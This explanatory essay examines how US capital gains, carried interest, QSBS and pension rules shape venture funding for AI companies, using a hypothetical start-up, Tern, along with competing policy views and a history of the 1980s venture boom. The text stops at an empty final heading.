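# How Tax and Securities Policy on Venture Capital Affects the Pace of AI Development

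## How start-ups are financed, taxed and regulated

Venture capital is equity investment in young, risky private companies that could grow quickly. The investor buys newly issued shares, waits several years, and profits only if someone later pays more for them. Technology start-ups rely on this money because banks rarely lend to firms with few physical assets, uncertain prospects and years of losses ahead (Gompers and Lerner, *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?*, 1998). Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Genentech all had venture backing. AI companies raised $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of venture investment worldwide, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. About three quarters of that sum went to American firms.

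Government policy affects the flow of venture capital. Capital gains tax takes part of the profit when an investor sells shares. Pension rules determine whether some of the largest pools of savings can be invested in venture capital, and securities law limits who may buy shares in companies not listed on a stock exchange. People disagree about whether changing these rules would speed up AI development, slow it or redirect it. Much of the disagreement depends on who owns a start-up and who pays tax on it.

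Tern is a hypothetical company that makes AI software for checking engineering drawings. Two founders start it, and eight years later a larger company buys it for $1 billion. Few start-ups do nearly as well, but a successful one shows where the taxes fall.

### Founders, employees and the company

Tern's founders incorporate the company and buy 8 million shares for $800. They owe no tax on the purchase because they paid what the shares were worth. Founders usually have to earn their shares by staying for several years, and they file a form with the tax authority within 30 days of buying them so that any later rise in value counts as a capital gain rather than pay.

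If they had taken jobs at a large technology company, they would have owed income and payroll taxes on their wages each year. The top federal income tax rate on wages stays at 37% for 2026, according to the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS (2025), and applies to income above $640,600 for a single person. By contrast, under the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*, a gain on shares arises only when the owner sells, and it is long-term if the owner held the shares for more than a year. The top rate on long-term gains is 20%, and high earners also owe a 3.8% tax on investment income, for a total of 23.8%. The 37% and 20% rates both continue into 2027, according to Bell (2026) in *More capital gains will be taxed less in 2027*.

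The founders set aside 2 million shares for employee options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, and it lets a company with little cash compete for engineers. When an employee exercises an ordinary option by buying the share, the difference between the share's value and the fixed price is taxed as wages. A second type, the incentive stock option, can turn the whole profit into a long-term capital gain, but only if the employee keeps the shares for at least a year after buying them and two years after the grant. Buying the shares before the company is sold takes cash, and they may end up worthless. Many employees therefore wait until the sale, exercise their options and sell the shares on the same day, and pay tax at wage rates.

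Tern would owe 21% federal tax on its profits, but in most years it has none because it spends more than it earns. It carries those losses forward to offset later profits. Once a company makes a profit, that profit can be taxed twice. Out of $100 of profit, $79 remains after corporate tax. If the shares rise in value by that $79, an owner who sells them and pays the top rate keeps about $60 of the gain.

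### Raising money under securities law

In its first year Tern sells 2.5 million new shares at $1.20 each to an angel investor, a wealthy individual investing her own money. This seed round of $3 million pays for a prototype. A year later a venture fund buys another 2.5 million shares at $4.80, for $12 million. This round, called Series A, is close to the 2025 average of $11.8 million that the OECD gives for early-stage AI deals. In year five a large technology company buys 5 million shares at $26, for $130 million, again close to the average, which is $131 million for later-stage deals. The chip-equipment maker ASML invested in this way in 2025, when it led a €1.7 billion round for the French AI company Mistral. Late rounds pay for expansion abroad and for infrastructure such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

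None of these rounds triggers a tax bill. Money that a company receives for new shares is not income, and the founders owe no tax on the paper value of their shares, which has risen from almost zero to $208 million.

Each funding round must comply with securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must either register every offer and sale of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, or find an exemption that covers it. The rule has no minimum size, and Loev and Gillies point out in *What Constitutes a Security* that it covers even a private sale to one person. To register, a company must publish a long document with audited accounts, the risks of the business and the terms of the sale, and it must keep reporting afterwards. The SEC checks the disclosure but does not judge whether the shares are a good buy.

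Tern does not register any of its securities. It sells shares to its investors under the exemptions for private offerings, which mostly limit it to accredited investors, the people and institutions that the law deems wealthy or expert enough to do without the disclosures that registration requires. An ordinary saver therefore has almost no way to buy Tern's shares. Its employee options fall under Rule 701, which the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) lists as the exemption for shares that a private company issues as pay.

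### The venture fund and carried interest

The Series A investor is a limited partnership, now the standard form for an American venture fund. The first modern venture firm, American Research and Development, started in 1946 as a publicly traded fund and sold its shares mostly to individuals because institutions were reluctant to invest. The first venture limited partnership followed in 1958, but the form became dominant only in the 1980s and 1990s.

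A venture capital fund has two classes of partner. The general partners manage the fund. They choose the companies, sit on their boards and release money as the companies reach agreed milestones. The limited partners, typically pension funds, endowments, insurers and rich individuals, supply nearly all the capital and must stay out of daily management to keep their limited liability. A fund usually lasts ten years, so its managers have to find buyers for its holdings within that time.

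The partnership pays no income tax. Its gains pass through to the partners, and each partner's tax depends on its own tax status. A wealthy individual owes up to 23.8% on a long-term gain. A pension fund owes nothing, although retirees generally pay income tax on their pensions later. Endowments are also mostly exempt, though the richest private universities pay an excise tax.

The managers' pay is the controversial part. *Taxation of Carried Interest* (Marples 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the common arrangement as "2 and 20". Each year the managers collect a fee of 2% of the invested assets, which is taxed as ordinary income. They also keep 20% of the profits, called carried interest, generally once the fund has reached a minimum return. The managers earn carried interest by working, but the law usually treats it as a capital gain, with a top rate of 20%, because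 income keeps its tax character when it passes through a partnership.

In 2017 Congress added the condition that the fund must have held the asset for more than three years, compared with one year for other investors. The Tax Policy Center puts the top rate on earlier sales at 40.8%, including the 3.8% investment tax, though Marples thinks managers who are active in the fund probably don't owe that 3.8%. The condition seems to affect few managers, since funds usually hold their investments for five to seven years.

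Critics argue that carried interest is pay for labour and that two people with equal earnings should owe equal tax. Their case is stronger because managers put up little of the capital themselves, about 3% in private equity funds raised in 2005. Defenders answer that a higher tax would discourage people from starting funds, and some add that part of the profit share is a return on the reputation managers have built, much like the value of a family business. Marples finds it unclear how much the current tax treatment promotes innovation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that taxing carried interest as ordinary income would raise $14 billion over ten years, a modest sum by federal standards. An increase was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Bramwell (2026) reported a think tank's analysis in *Carried Interest Tax Hike Would Barely Dent Federal Debt, Analysis Finds*.

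### The sale and the tax bill

Investors get their money out at the exit, which for a successful company means an acquisition or a stock market listing. Listings have tended to pay better. In a 1988 study that Gompers and Lerner cite, each dollar of venture capital invested in companies that went public earned a profit of $1.95 over an average of 4.2 years, compared with 40 cents over 3.7 years for companies that were acquired.

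The choice between a listing and an acquisition also affects when tax is due. A listing by itself creates no tax, because nobody has to sell. After a listing, a venture fund typically hands the shares to its partners instead of selling them, because a sale would create an immediate tax liability that some partners would prefer to avoid. Shareholders who are bought out for cash can't delay the tax by keeping their shares, but they can often postpone it if the buyer pays in its own shares.

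Tern's buyer pays $50 a share in cash for 20 million shares. The table shows who gains and how much tax they owe if the fund's other investments break even and nobody can use the exemption for qualified small business stock (QSBS). We also assume that pension funds and endowments supplied 70% of the fund's capital, close to their 68% share of all venture commitments in 1994, and that employees hold ordinary options with an average exercise price of $5.

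| Holder | Gain | Federal tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders | $400 million | $95.2 million | 23.8% |
| Employees, exercising on the day of the sale | $90 million | up to $33.3 million | up to 37% |
| Angel investor | $122 million | $29.0 million | 23.8% |
| Fund: managers' carried interest | $22.6 million | $4.5 million | 20% |
| Fund: wealthy individuals | $27.1 million | $6.5 million | 23.8% |
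| Fund: pension funds and endowments | $63.3 million | none | 0% |
| Technology company | $120 million | $25.2 million | 21% |

The venture fund made $113 million on Tern, and its partners together owe about $11 million in tax, just under 10% of the gain. A higher capital gains rate would cost the founders far more than it would cost the fund. It would not affect the technology company, because corporations pay the corporate rate on their gains.

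Even the 23.8% rate overstates what a patient investor pays. Suppose she invests $100 and it grows by 10% a year for ten years. Taxing the growth at 23.8% every year would leave her with $208. Taxing the whole gain at 23.8% at the end leaves her with $221, because the money she would have paid in tax each year stays invested and grows. A yearly tax would have to be only 17.3% to leave her with the same $221, and economists call this the effective rate. It falls further with faster growth or a longer wait. Tern's angel investor held her shares for seven years while they gained about 70% a year, so her effective rate was 9%. An owner who never sells can avoid the tax entirely, since heirs don't owe it on growth that came before the owner's death.

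Other features of the tax push the effective rate up. An investor can set a loss on a failed start-up against gains elsewhere, but against only $3,000 a year of other income. This limit matters because most start-up investments fail. Gains are also taxed without adjustment for inflation. In an example from *Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break* (Ehsan, 2026), a share bought for $1,000 in 2005 now carries a taxable gain of $4,000, of which only $3,400 is more than inflation. At 23.8% the tax is $952, or 28% of the real gain. Congress left inflation adjustment out of its latest budget bill, according to *Conservatives eye using Treasury to index capital gains to inflation* (Halaschak, 2026). White House officials then scheduled a meeting for 4 December 2026 on making the change by executive action, though no text had been written. The change would barely reduce the taxable gain of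 Tern's founders, because they paid only $800 for their shares.

### Supply and demand for venture capital

Gompers and Lerner use a supply and demand diagram to link taxes to the amount that start-ups raise. The price in the diagram is the return that investors expect. Supply is investors' willingness to fund start-ups, and it slopes upward because a higher expected return attracts more money. Demand is founders' wish for funding, which Gompers and Lerner represent by the number of companies able to offer a given return. It slopes downward because fewer companies can offer 30% a year than 15%.

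A tax on investors shifts the supply of venture capital by changing the return they require. If investors could earn 12% tax-free elsewhere, a tax-exempt pension fund would accept 12% from a venture fund of equal risk, but an individual who loses 23.8% of each year's return to tax would need 15.7%, or somewhat less if the tax is deferred. A higher tax would raise the individual's required return further.

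Gompers and Lerner, following the economist James Poterba, argue that taxing founders' capital gains affects the demand for venture capital. An engineer taxed at the top rate keeps 63 cents of an extra dollar of salary, but as a founder she would keep 76 cents of a dollar's gain on her shares. If Congress cuts the capital gains rate, founding a company becomes more attractive relative to a salaried job, so more people try it and they bring better projects to investors. Investors then put in more money even if their own tax has not changed.

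The size of the increase depends on the slope of the supply curve, which Gompers and Lerner draw as nearly flat. Investors can get similar cash flows from other securities, so they ask for a return that just compensates them for the risk and will supply a great deal of money at that return. Differences in tax rates make the curve slope up slightly. Gompers and Lerner think the curve also had a steep section until a 1979 ruling allowed pension funds to invest in venture capital.

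Let *r* be the expected return and *Q* the amount invested, with supply *r = a + bQ* and demand *r = c − dQ*. If a tax cut for founders raises *c* by *x* points, *Q* rises by *x/(b + d)* and *r* by *bx/(b + d)*. When supply is flat, *b* is close to zero, so nearly all of the effect is on the amount invested rather than the return. Suppose *x* is 2 points, and each extra $10 billion of investment lowers the return on the demand curve by 1 point and raises it on the supply curve by 0.1 point. Investment then grows by about $18 billion and the return by less than 0.2 points. If the supply curve instead rose by 3 points per $10 billion, the same tax cut would add only $5 billion of investment and raise the return by 1.5 points.

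Capital gains tax falls on individual investors but not on pension funds and endowments. As long as these institutions have spare money to invest at the going return, they can replace the individuals who drop out, so the amount invested and the pre-tax return need not change much. If the tax raised the return that every investor requires, the amount invested would fall and the pre-tax return would rise by nearly as much as the required return.

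There are good reasons to assume a flat supply curve, but nobody has measured it directly. Gompers and Lerner could not observe expected returns, because venture funds at the time carried private companies at cost until a sale or listing years later. The assumption is also less obviously true when single companies seek billions of dollars. The five largest AI deals of 2025 accounted for nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the OECD's total for the year.

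### From policy to AI progress

To change the pace of AI development, a tax or securities rule has to change how much money start-ups raise. It can do this by changing the after-tax return that founders or investors expect, or by changing who may invest. Start-ups spend the money on compute and staff, which they use to build more capable AI systems.

The OECD credits venture capital with supplying the large upfront sums that companies need to develop, train and deploy advanced AI systems, though it adds that the underlying science came from decades of government-funded research. Its account describes where the money went, but not how much more slowly AI would have developed with, say, a tenth less venture capital.

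A policy's effect can also weaken at any step in this chain. If the capital gains rate rose by ten points, each of Tern's founders would keep $132 million instead of $152 million. Probably few founders would give up over that difference, though one who expects a much smaller payout might stay in a salaried job. The tax on the pension funds behind the Series A round would not change. If Tern raised less, it could cut its sales budget before its compute budget. And where chips and experienced researchers are scarce, some of any extra money only raises chip prices and researchers' pay.

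## Four views on what financial policy can do to AI

Most people who write about financial policy and AI take one of four positions. Venture investors say that light taxes and easy fundraising built the American technology industry and will keep it ahead in AI. Sceptics answer that these rules barely affect the organisations that pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Others want to tax AI or capital to slow AI's adoption or development. A fourth group would change what investment pays for, or who owns the companies, rather than how much is invested. These positions can overlap, since someone may think capital gains tax is irrelevant to AI and still want the public to own shares in AI companies.

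### Light taxes and easy fundraising

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade group for American venture firms, bases its case on the long wait and high risk of failure that start-up investors accept. According to its *Taxes*, tax policy "determines whether the next generation of groundbreaking companies is built in America".

The association defends a tax break for almost everyone in the Tern example. It wants Congress to keep the QSBS exemption for founders and early employees, who accept modest pay in exchange for shares. It also wants fund managers to keep paying capital gains rates on carried interest, because a share of a distant profit ties them to the founders for years. Companies would still be able to deduct the whole cost of research in the year they pay for it, known as expensing, which leaves them more cash for hiring. NVCA's *Artificial Intelligence* credits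 venture-backed start-ups with leading the development of breakthrough AI, and it puts AI's share of American venture investment in 2025 at 64.5% by value.

Some groups want to widen these advantages. TECNA's *Innovation Coalition*, a submission to House Republican tax teams, asks Congress to expand the QSBS exemption. Carta, whose software keeps start-ups' share records, is lobbying for the INVEST Act, which is meant to give more companies and investors access to private capital. The House passed the bill by 302 votes to 123 in December 2025, but the Senate had not taken it up by July 2026, when Carta's *Not all boats rise with the AI IPO tide* (2026) urged readers to contact their senators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also supports the bill. According to Carta's *AI's inflection point and what it means for policy* (2026), he told Congress that over-regulation had raised the cost of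 capital, the yearly return a company must offer to attract investors or lenders. He was referring mainly to banks and small borrowers.

The fiercest opposition is to taxing unrealised gains, the rise in value of shares that the owner has not sold. In *America Needs More Innovation, Not Expropriation*, the investor Joe Lonsdale attacks Senator Ron Wyden's plan for an annual tax of this kind on people worth at least $1 billion or with three years of income above $100 million. Lonsdale expects them to sell many of their assets to pay the tax, and thinks it would erode America's advantage in creating start-ups. Founders may hold almost all their wealth in shares that are not publicly traded, so they would struggle to raise the cash. Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would partly avoid this problem. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains that the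 Act would tax only tradable securities every year. Owners of assets that are hard to value could wait until they sell, and would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting.

Investors are more divided over tax policy than their trade body's position suggests. According to Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed Donald Trump after President Biden floated a tax on unrealised gains in 2024. Vinod Khosla, another prominent investor, argues for bold federal tax reform but opposes California's proposed one-time tax of 5% on residents worth more than $1 billion. Ma (2026) reported that Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, called the California tax "horrendous" for innovation, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said he was "perfectly fine" with it.

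*The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against taxing capital more heavily. It reasons that owners of capital respond to a tax by investing less, so workers get fewer and older tools, produce less and earn lower wages. Michel adds that existing corporate and capital gains taxes, which together take up to about 40% of a company's profit, would apply to any extraordinary profits from AI.

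This argument depends on investors and founders changing their behaviour in response to tax. If they would have acted the same way at a higher rate, the tax break gives them money without producing any extra start-ups. The extra investment must also reach companies that advance AI, and staying ahead of other countries must be worth giving up what the lost revenue could have bought. NVCA gives no estimate of how much investment would disappear at higher rates. Its members would gain from lower taxes whether or not investment increased, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

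### Doubts that these rules reach frontier AI

The sceptical argument predates the AI boom. In 1989 James Poterba focused on founders because most venture fund money came from investors who did not pay individual capital gains tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Taxes, Innovation and Growth* (1999) estimated that individuals who paid the tax had supplied only about 12% of venture capital in 1994.

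The report also argued that a general cut in the rate is a poor way to help start-ups. Formal venture capital made up only about 1% of American investment in 1997, so nearly all the benefit would go to owners of other assets, such as property and shares in mature companies. A general cut might even hurt start-ups, because Congress already taxed certain small-company shares at a lower rate, and cutting the tax on everything else would narrow that advantage.

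Angel investors are wealthy individuals who do pay tax on their gains, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that informal investment was about twice the size of formal venture capital. But many angels back people they know in industries where they once worked, and the Service expects these investors to care less about tax than passive investors do.

The sceptics also have to consider whether the tax affects founders. Gompers and Lerner found that venture investment was higher when capital gains rates were lower, but the effect was statistically significant only for money from pension funds, which don't pay the tax. They attributed this to the tax's effect on founders. The Congressional Research Service instead suspected that something else had caused the changes in both tax rates and investment, since an entrepreneur has few substitutes for his own company and should be less sensitive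 to tax than someone choosing among many shares. Neither reading settles the matter, and the Congressional Research Service concedes that the lack of a visible link between tax rates and venture capital "does not mean very much" when so much else was changing.

The argument looks stronger for frontier AI than it did for the start-ups of the 1990s, because the sums are much larger. Carta reports that American venture firms raised about $72 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The five largest AI deals of 2025 needed almost as much as the firms raised that year, so venture firms could hardly have paid for them alone and still funded thousands of other companies, even with money left over from earlier years. Only about a fifth of active venture firms own a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Much of the remaining money comes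 from technology companies, foreign state funds and other investors who do not pay the individual capital gains tax.

A tax on company profits would also take little from the labs at present. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But he argues that the tax code still matters a great deal, because rules such as faster deductions for equipment and state tax exemptions for data centres partly fund the AI boom. One can accept this and still doubt that capital gains tax matters, because the equipment rules directly lower the tax bills of large, profitable companies.

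Few people now make the sceptical argument about frontier AI as a whole, and sceptics more often doubt a single rule. For instance, Equitable Growth's *The qualified small business stock exclusion overwhelmingly benefits the wealthy* (2025) finds "little or no evidence" that the QSBS exemption promotes growth or innovation. This claim is about start-ups in general and leaves open whether the exemption affects AI companies.

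Investor taxes hardly matter for frontier AI only if untaxed investors have enough spare money to replace those a tax drives away, and if founders and senior researchers would do much the same work at a higher tax rate. In a new lab's founding stage, as in any other company's, people give up large salaries for shares. If taxes kept even a few important labs from forming, it would not matter whether later investors were taxed.

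### Taxes meant to slow AI

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal quoted Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, calling a tax on compute "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (MIT, *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article*, 2026). The idea had spread quickly. The economist Anton Korinek told the newspaper that six months earlier he would have heard it only "in very select circles". *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) repeats Korinek's remark, then argues against the tax.

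Johnson is concerned about how fast machines replace workers. Part of the economic case for slowing automation is that the tax code may encourage too much of it. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labour faces an effective tax rate of about 25%, against about 5% for equipment and software. With a gap like that, a company could save money by automating a job even when the worker and the machine cost the same before tax, and a tax on machines would remove the distortion. Michel disputes the estimate, saying that it mishandles the timing of deductions. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, also denies that the code favours automation, since companies can already deduct all of their workers' pay.

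Most politicians who propose an AI tax are concerned about jobs, as Johnson is, or want revenue. Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, wants one "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Wyden would remove investment incentives for data centres and add a new tax, and his Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper presents the plan as a source of money for affected communities and workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill model use. Their stated subject is economic risk, which they contrast with the dangers of more capable systems, the focus of most AI safety research.

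Wamhoff and colleagues sort the main AI taxes by purpose: a fairer distribution of income, compensation for specific harms such as job loss and pollution, and public ownership. They don't list slower development of frontier models as a purpose. Ramzanali comes closer to that goal with a list of 34 options that includes higher capital gains taxes and the repeal of QSBS, and says taxes can "discourage layoffs and speculative investment". In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute also objects to public money supporting "speculative AI growth", mainly because of the cost to schools, public budgets and household electricity bills.

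The goals of raising money and slowing AI also partly conflict. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax which sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Casar's jobs programme would therefore get the most money if the tax did not discourage the companies that pay it. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily across the economy, because they worry more about the national debt than about AI.

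Few proposals would use finance to slow frontier AI development, and most of them come from blogs and forums about catastrophic risks from AI. The most direct is *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a 2023 forum post. It argues that companies racing for profit take safety risks that markets won't correct, so a government should make AI less profitable and let investment fall. The post suggests taxing AI profits at rates from 20% to 80% and spending some of the proceeds on safety research. It estimates that paying the roughly 400 safety researchers then working would have cost about $160 million a year. The post describes its ideas as off-the-cuff and says the tax could also shrink the safety teams inside AI companies. *Data Taxation*, another forum post, proposes a tax on training data, explicitly to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with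 broadly human abilities.

Other writers on AI risk mention investment only in passing. *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists dozens of possible ways to slow AI, not all of which Stein-Perlman endorses. One is "Decrease investment in AI labs", with no suggestion of how to do it.

More recent proposals focus on compute. The 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes capping the computing power each company may spend on research and taxing companies more heavily as they approach the cap. It rejects a flat token tax as a remedy for catastrophic risk because the danger comes from more capable models, while the tax falls on wider use. A token tax might still slow research a little by reducing revenue, which companies use to attract investment that they then spend on research. The essay considers this effect too indirect to rely on.

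In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, instead of a tax, labs disclose how they use their compute and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. Hardly anyone in this literature argues for slowing the frontier labs through higher capital gains tax or stricter securities law. A limit on compute restricts research directly, whereas a tax on shareholders affects it only by changing investors' decisions and, through them, a company's budget.

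Opponents of AI taxes often agree with supporters about the immediate effect. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, warns that a compute tax would raise costs and discourage adoption. Korinek and Lee Lockwood write in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that such a tax would discourage the building of data centres. For someone who wants AI to slow down, both warnings are arguments for the tax. Supporters still have to show that labs could not absorb the cost or replace the lost money, and that the cuts would fall on research rather than on customers. They must also answer ITIF's claim that investment would move abroad, and persuade people that the extra time is worth the delay in AI's benefits.

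### Changing the direction or ownership of investment

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, would use tax to change which research AI companies do. They argue that companies spend too little on safety because the rewards from powerful models are private while the public bears much of the harm. Their plan, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), would reward safety research through the existing research tax credits and give consumers a credit for buying safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would face rising penalties, which would fund public safety research. Eyal and Arbel want to do this "while preserving innovation incentives", so they do not aim to slow the industry.

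The plan requires tax officials to tell safety research from ordinary product development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be both. If a company gets a credit for safety work it would have done anyway, it can spend the savings on making its models more powerful. Unless the government pays the credit in cash, it is also worth little to companies that owe no tax, which for now include the leading independent labs.

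Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, also law professors, focus on ownership. Under their proposal, companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares, which a public fund would hold. Polcz and Bearer-Friend write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that the purpose is to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner of AI". They argue that the public's writing and data made the models possible, and that shareholders will otherwise collect most of the gain when AI replaces paid work. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a similar bill in June 2026 that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz stress that the fund would get seats on company boards, so it could block decisions that harm the public. President Trump and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have talked about a voluntary version.

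A transfer of shares takes no cash out of a company, so it need not slow research directly, but investors might put in less new money if they feared a second levy. The public fund would also have to vote for goals other than a higher share price. Peter Coy, a journalist excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, asks how the fund's managers should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. He thinks regulation is more likely to prevent catastrophes.

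### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is about facts that evidence could in principle settle, such as what caused past venture booms. NVCA's case is stronger if the tax cuts of 1978 and 1981 produced the boom of the early 1980s, and weaker if the boom came mainly from new technology or from the 1979 ruling that let pension funds invest in venture capital. If the ruling was the main cause, changing a financial rule can still matter, but most of the argument is about a different rule.

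People also disagree about the marginal investor, the one who supplies the last dollar and would withdraw it if the expected return fell slightly. Taxed individuals could provide a small part of all funding and still matter if nobody else would replace them.

A third dispute is over how much investment responds to tax. The effect on total funding depends on both this answer and the previous one. Suppose a tax falls on 12% of the money behind AI, the share that taxed individuals supplied to venture funds in 1994, and those investors cut back by 20%. Total funding drops by 2.4%, or by 1.2% if untaxed investors fill half the gap. If the tax fell on all the money and nobody filled the gap, the same response would cut funding by 20%. Supporters and opponents of a tax can therefore agree on how much a typical investor responds and still expect very different results.

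A funding cut may not slow AI research immediately. In an illustrative lab that Larsen and Dean describe, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. If such a lab lost a tenth of its funding, it could protect its research for a while by serving fewer customers, but it would then lose revenue and have more trouble raising money later.

Finally, money and people that leave one activity go somewhere else. An investor who gives up on AI start-ups might buy property, invest abroad or buy shares in a large technology company that is building frontier models. An engineer who decides against founding Tern because of a higher capital gains tax might take a job at a frontier lab. The tax would then slow the start-up and speed up the lab.

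## What caused the American venture boom of the 1980s

American venture partnerships raised $427 million in 1978 and almost $5.5 billion in 1983, both in 1994 dollars. Within those five years, Congress cut capital gains tax twice, the Department of Labor let pension funds hold some risky investments, and the economy went through two recessions and then recovered strongly. The pension ruling probably did more than the tax cuts to increase the supply of venture capital, although venture investors usually credit the tax cuts. The changes came so close together that researchers have struggled to separate their effects.

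### The small industry before the boom

The president of MIT, a Harvard Business School professor and several local business leaders founded American Research and Development in 1946 to back companies that used wartime technology. Its returns depended heavily on the $70,000 it invested in the computer maker Digital Equipment in 1957. According to Financial History (2023), the firm returned 15.8% a year from 1946 to 1971, but would have returned only 7.4% without Digital.

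In 1958 Congress tried to increase the supply of venture capital by creating small business investment companies. These were licensed private firms that could borrow up to three dollars from the government, at the Treasury's own interest rate, for each dollar of capital they raised. They multiplied in the 1960s and then collapsed. Gompers and Lerner blame government guarantees for encouraging the firms to take too much risk. Even with this help, venture capital never attracted more than a few hundred million dollars a year in its first three decades.

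Investors in a venture capital fund pledge money that the fund draws on over the next few years. These new commitments fell from $506 million in 1969 to $20 million in 1975, in 1987 dollars. Over the same period, Congress raised the top capital gains rate from 27.5% to 35%, and the stock market fell steeply in 1973 and 1974.

President Gerald Ford signed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) on 2 September 1974, according to Financial History (2024). The law was meant to protect workers' pensions. It required a pension manager to act with the care of a "prudent man" familiar with such matters, but left open whether a court would judge each investment separately. A single start-up will probably fail, so buying its shares could look imprudent even if it was a sensible part of a large portfolio. Most managers kept to ordinary shares and bonds, as did many endowments, although the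 law did not cover them.

The pension law can't have started the drought, because commitments fell by about three quarters between 1969 and 1973, before Ford signed it. The law may have prolonged the drought, but the evidence from the time is mixed. *Interpreting the Prudent Man Rule of ERISA* reported that uncertainty about the rule had led some pension managers to avoid young companies, but also that managers had moved towards bonds and large companies after the market fell. *Prudent Investing* attributed much of the shift from shares to bonds to market conditions.

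### Two tax cuts and a pension ruling

Venture investors lobbied on pensions as well as taxes. David Morgenthaler, president of the NVCA, testified at the hearings published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Pension Simplification and Investment Rules* (1977). The Department of Labor's staff were already sympathetic. According to *Prudence Under ERISA*, they had said publicly that a manager should consider how an investment affects the risk of the whole portfolio.

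A 1978 law cut the top capital gains rate from 35% to 28%, and a 1981 law cut it to 20%. The pension ruling came between the two laws. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 June 1979, though Financial History dates it to 21 June and some other accounts to 1978 or early 1979. Pension managers therefore had no final rule to rely on before late June 1979, though they may have expected one.

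The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a proposal that would make it easier to offer private assets in workers' retirement accounts, describes what the 1979 regulation requires. A manager satisfies the duty of prudence by properly considering the relevant facts and acting accordingly. Those facts include the investment's role in the portfolio, diversification, the plan's need for cash and its expected return. If a $1 billion pension fund put $20 million into venture partnerships and lost all of it, the fund would lose 2% of its portfolio, and a manager who had weighed that risk against the possible gain would have met the standard.

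The department called this a clarification. *Every Rotten Idea Since Adam*, a historical paper on the debate, argues that it was a "massive shift" in the meaning of prudence, and that lawyers, financiers and officials knew it at the time. Trust law had treated risk as something to avoid, but the new standard followed modern portfolio theory, which holds that a risky asset can be worth owning if it improves the portfolio's overall balance of risk and return.

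The table's figures for commitments to venture funds and investor shares come from Gompers and Lerner. The tax rates come from James Poterba up to 1987 and from the Congressional Research Service after that. The rates for 1978 and 1981 are averages because they changed during the year.

| Year | New commitments to partnerships (1994 dollars) | Share from pension funds | Share from individuals | Top capital gains rate |
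|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $427 million | 15% | 32% | 33.8% |
| 1979 | $483 million | 31% | 23% | 28% |
| 1980 | $1,245 million | 30% | 16% | 28% |
| 1981 | $1,712 million | 23% | 23% | 23.7% |
| 1983 | $5,453 million | 31% | 21% | 20% |
| 1985 | $4,191 million | 33% | 13% | 20% |
| 1987 | $5,378 million | 39% | 12% | 28% |
| 1989 | $3,458 million | 36% | 6% | 33% |
| 1991 | $1,529 million | 42% | 12% | 28% |
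| 1994 | $4,766 million | 47% | 12% | 28% |

Sources disagree about the figure for 1978, which matters because many comparisons start there. In 1987 dollars, Poterba's series for the whole industry jumps from $68 million in 1977 to $978 million in 1978, then drops to $449 million in 1979. His figures for independent partnerships total only $349 million for 1978, which is close to Gompers and Lerner's number after adjusting for inflation. The larger figure probably includes small business investment companies and the venture arms of big corporations.

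Both series rose sharply in 1978, so the recovery began before the pension ruling was final and before the 28% tax rate had applied for a full year. Investors may have anticipated the changes or responded to something else, such as better companies to invest in.

Another pension rule may have mattered. *ERISA's Plan Asset Rule and the Institutionalization of Venture Capital, 1974-1986* argues that historians have given the prudence ruling too much credit. Even after 1979, a venture firm that took pension money risked becoming subject to the pension law's strict duties itself. In 1986, the Department of Labor completed a rule that exempted qualifying venture funds from those duties. Pension funds' average share of commitments rose from 31% in 1979-1985 to 46% in 1986-1994, which fits this account. But pension funds were already committing more than $1 billion a year by 1983, so the 1986 rule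 better explains why their money stayed in the industry than why the boom began.

### Where the new money came from

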